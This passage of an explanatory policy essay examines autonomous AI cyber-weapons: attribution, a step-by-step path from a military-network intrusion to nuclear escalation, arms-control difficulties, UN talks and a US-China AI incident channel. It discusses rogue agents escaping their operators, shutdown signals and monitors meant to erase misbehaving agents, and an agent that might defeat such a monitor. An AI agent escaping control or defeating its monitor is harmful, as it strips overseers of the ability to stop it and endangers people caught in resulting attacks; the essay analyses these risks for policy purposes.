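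There is a good case that these fears are exaggerated. Investigators have become much better at attribution, and since 2014 American prosecutors have charged named Chinese and Russian officers with hacking. Running a large model also creates records that ordinary malware doesn't, because someone has to buy or rent the chips, pay for electricity and often log in to an account. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign through activity on its own service, and OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack about a day after it began investigating.

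These records help most when the attacker uses a commercial service. A government running an open-weight model in its own data centre doesn't have to show its logs to anyone, and a stolen cloud account leads investigators first to its owner. Investigators will probably trace many large campaigns eventually, but in a military crisis leaders may have to respond long before then.

### From a misread intrusion to a nuclear crisis

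The HACCA researchers think an attack on banks or hospitals would be unlikely to lead to nuclear war, because governments would have time to calm the situation. A state that deliberately wrecked a rival's ports or power grid would probably have prepared for a conventional war already. They worry more about military networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The route to a crisis would look like this:

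1. During a confrontation, one state sends an agent into its rival's conventional military network.
2. That network shares satellites, software or communication lines with the rival's nuclear command.
3. The agent spreads into the shared systems, or the rival finds it close to them and can't tell what it is for.
4. The rival's leaders suspect that the intruder is preparing the way for a strike that would disarm them.
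5. They feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them.

In the 1990s American officials discovered a weakness that might have let outsiders send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Senior commanders have since judged the cyber threat to American nuclear command to be fairly minimal, largely because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation will connect more of it.

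Agents could add to the danger by making intrusions more frequent and less predictable. Suppose each operation against a military network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disturbing a nuclear system in a crisis. With 50 operations a year, the yearly chance of at least one such accident is 0.5 per cent. With 5,000, it is 39 per cent. A criminal's agent or a rogue agent could cause the same accident, and the victim might blame a rival government.

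The last step is the least convincing, because leaders who find an intruder but see no missiles could have hours or days to investigate. Writers on nuclear risk stress how little time leaders would have because a Russian land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, but that limit applies only after a launch. The danger is much greater if the agent blinds the sensors that detect launches, or if leaders discover the agent at the same time as they receive a false warning.

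History is reassuring too. Decades of cyber attacks between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, and no country treated NotPetya as a reason for war. Governments know how destructive a nuclear exchange would be, and many have hotlines for crises. In 2013, the United States and Russia extended theirs to cover cyber incidents, although the Kremlin said in 2024 that the line was not in use.

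This record is weaker evidence about autonomous agents than it first appears. People ran most of those operations and could pause or abandon them. Forty years is also a short time in which to observe a rare event. Even if the chance of a cyber attack causing a nuclear crisis were 7 per cent a year, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing no such crisis in that time. The rarity of escalation is a good reason to think any one intrusion is unlikely to start a war, but it is weaker evidence about a world with a hundred times as many intrusions.

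### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

Dubber and Lazar expect a ban on these agents to fail, even if every state would be safer without them. Cyber-weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and they give small powers unusual leverage. The software is also easy to copy, so a government that agreed to destroy its agent could secretly keep the weights.

Restraint is hard mainly because cyber-weapons are difficult to inspect. Inspectors can count a country's missiles without making them useless, but if they examine an exploit, their government can fix the flaw it relies on and the exploit loses its value. Dubber and Lazar apply this argument to autonomous agents as well, but it fits them less well because an agent can find new flaws after a rival has fixed the old ones. An inspector could watch an agent attack a simulated network without learning which flaws it would use in a real one.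 The danger in inspecting an agent is that anyone with enough access to its weights could copy them and acquire the weapon.

Inspectors would also struggle to decide what counted as a weapon. An agent that a security company uses to test a bank's defences can attack a foreign bank if someone changes its instructions. Large data centres are easier to find than software, but their chips can also run weather forecasts and customer service programs.

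A ban can have some value without inspections. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons made them disreputable, even though it has no system for verifying compliance. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban on cyber agents might make defenders complacent, but they give no evidence for this, and governments could sign a treaty and still pay for defences.

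### Narrower limits

International law already sets some limits. In wartime, the law of armed conflict requires states to distinguish between military and civilian targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires many countries to review new weapons before using them. An agent that is likely enough to escape its operators might be unlawful, because nobody could reliably direct it at military targets. Outside war, states must take reasonable steps to stop activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. However, there is no strong system for enforcing these rules, and the law of armed conflict doesn't govern peacetime spying.

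Just Security also expects a blanket ban to fail and recommends a promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems. This promise has a better chance because a government gains little from an intrusion that its rival might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. It also needs no foreign inspectors, because each country can look for violations in its own networks. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a related principle, that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

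A promise to avoid nuclear systems would be hardest to keep where military networks handle both nuclear and conventional work. An agent can't avoid a nuclear system it doesn't recognise, and a government that told its rivals which systems to avoid would be giving them a list of valuable targets. Separating the networks would help more, but it is expensive and conflicts with the armed forces' desire to share data quickly.

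Just Security also recommends requiring senior political leaders to approve risky operations, based on a written assessment of the dangers. American law already requires presidential approval for covert action. A government could adopt this rule without trusting anyone else. It would make it harder for an ambitious agency or contractor to launch an agent alone, but approving a launch doesn't give a leader control over what the agent does afterward.

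The agent needs limits of its own. One proposal is a hidden shutdown signal that only the agent's makers know. Another is a separate program that monitors the agent and erases it if it behaves strangely. The HACCA researchers favour a monitor that errs towards shutting the agent down, because a failed mission usually does much less harm than an escape. Neither method has proved reliable for such an agent. The signal would still have to reach every copy, and an agent trained to defeat security software might defeat the monitor too.

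### Separate talks at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations separately for years. Vignard describes how talks on lethal autonomous weapons began in 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Outside experts and campaigners took part, and much of the debate concerned "meaningful human control". Russia had put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998, and groups of 15 to 25 governments later held the cyber talks behind closed doors. They agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and recommended some norms, but did not discuss human control of weapons.

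The two sets of talks usually involved different officials, even from the same foreign ministry. Autonomous cyber-weapons are relevant to both but could fail to get proper attention in either. National policy can have the same gap. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons excluded cyber systems, as did its 2023 revision. According to Vignard, people familiar with the original directive said the exclusion was a practical decision to avoid delaying an urgent policy.

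The cyber talks have since opened to all UN members, but governments still haven't agreed on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Combining the two subjects would close a gap, though it might slow both negotiations.

### The American-Chinese channel

The United States and China have made the most direct attempt to deal with AI incidents. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "communication channel" for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US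 AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that it gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which the Hugging Face attack might not have met.

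Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Such rules might have revealed the July attack sooner, but they would not necessarily cover an intelligence agency. If an agency lost control of a weapon, its government would have to admit it had built one in order to warn the other government.

By 10 November, Bessent was saying that the dialogue was under way and that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials still had to settle the channel's details. Trump also said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

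Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The account from China's state news agency quoted Xi's call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention military decisions. Neither account defined a major military action, and a government could easily argue that secretly placing an agent in a rival's power grid was not one.
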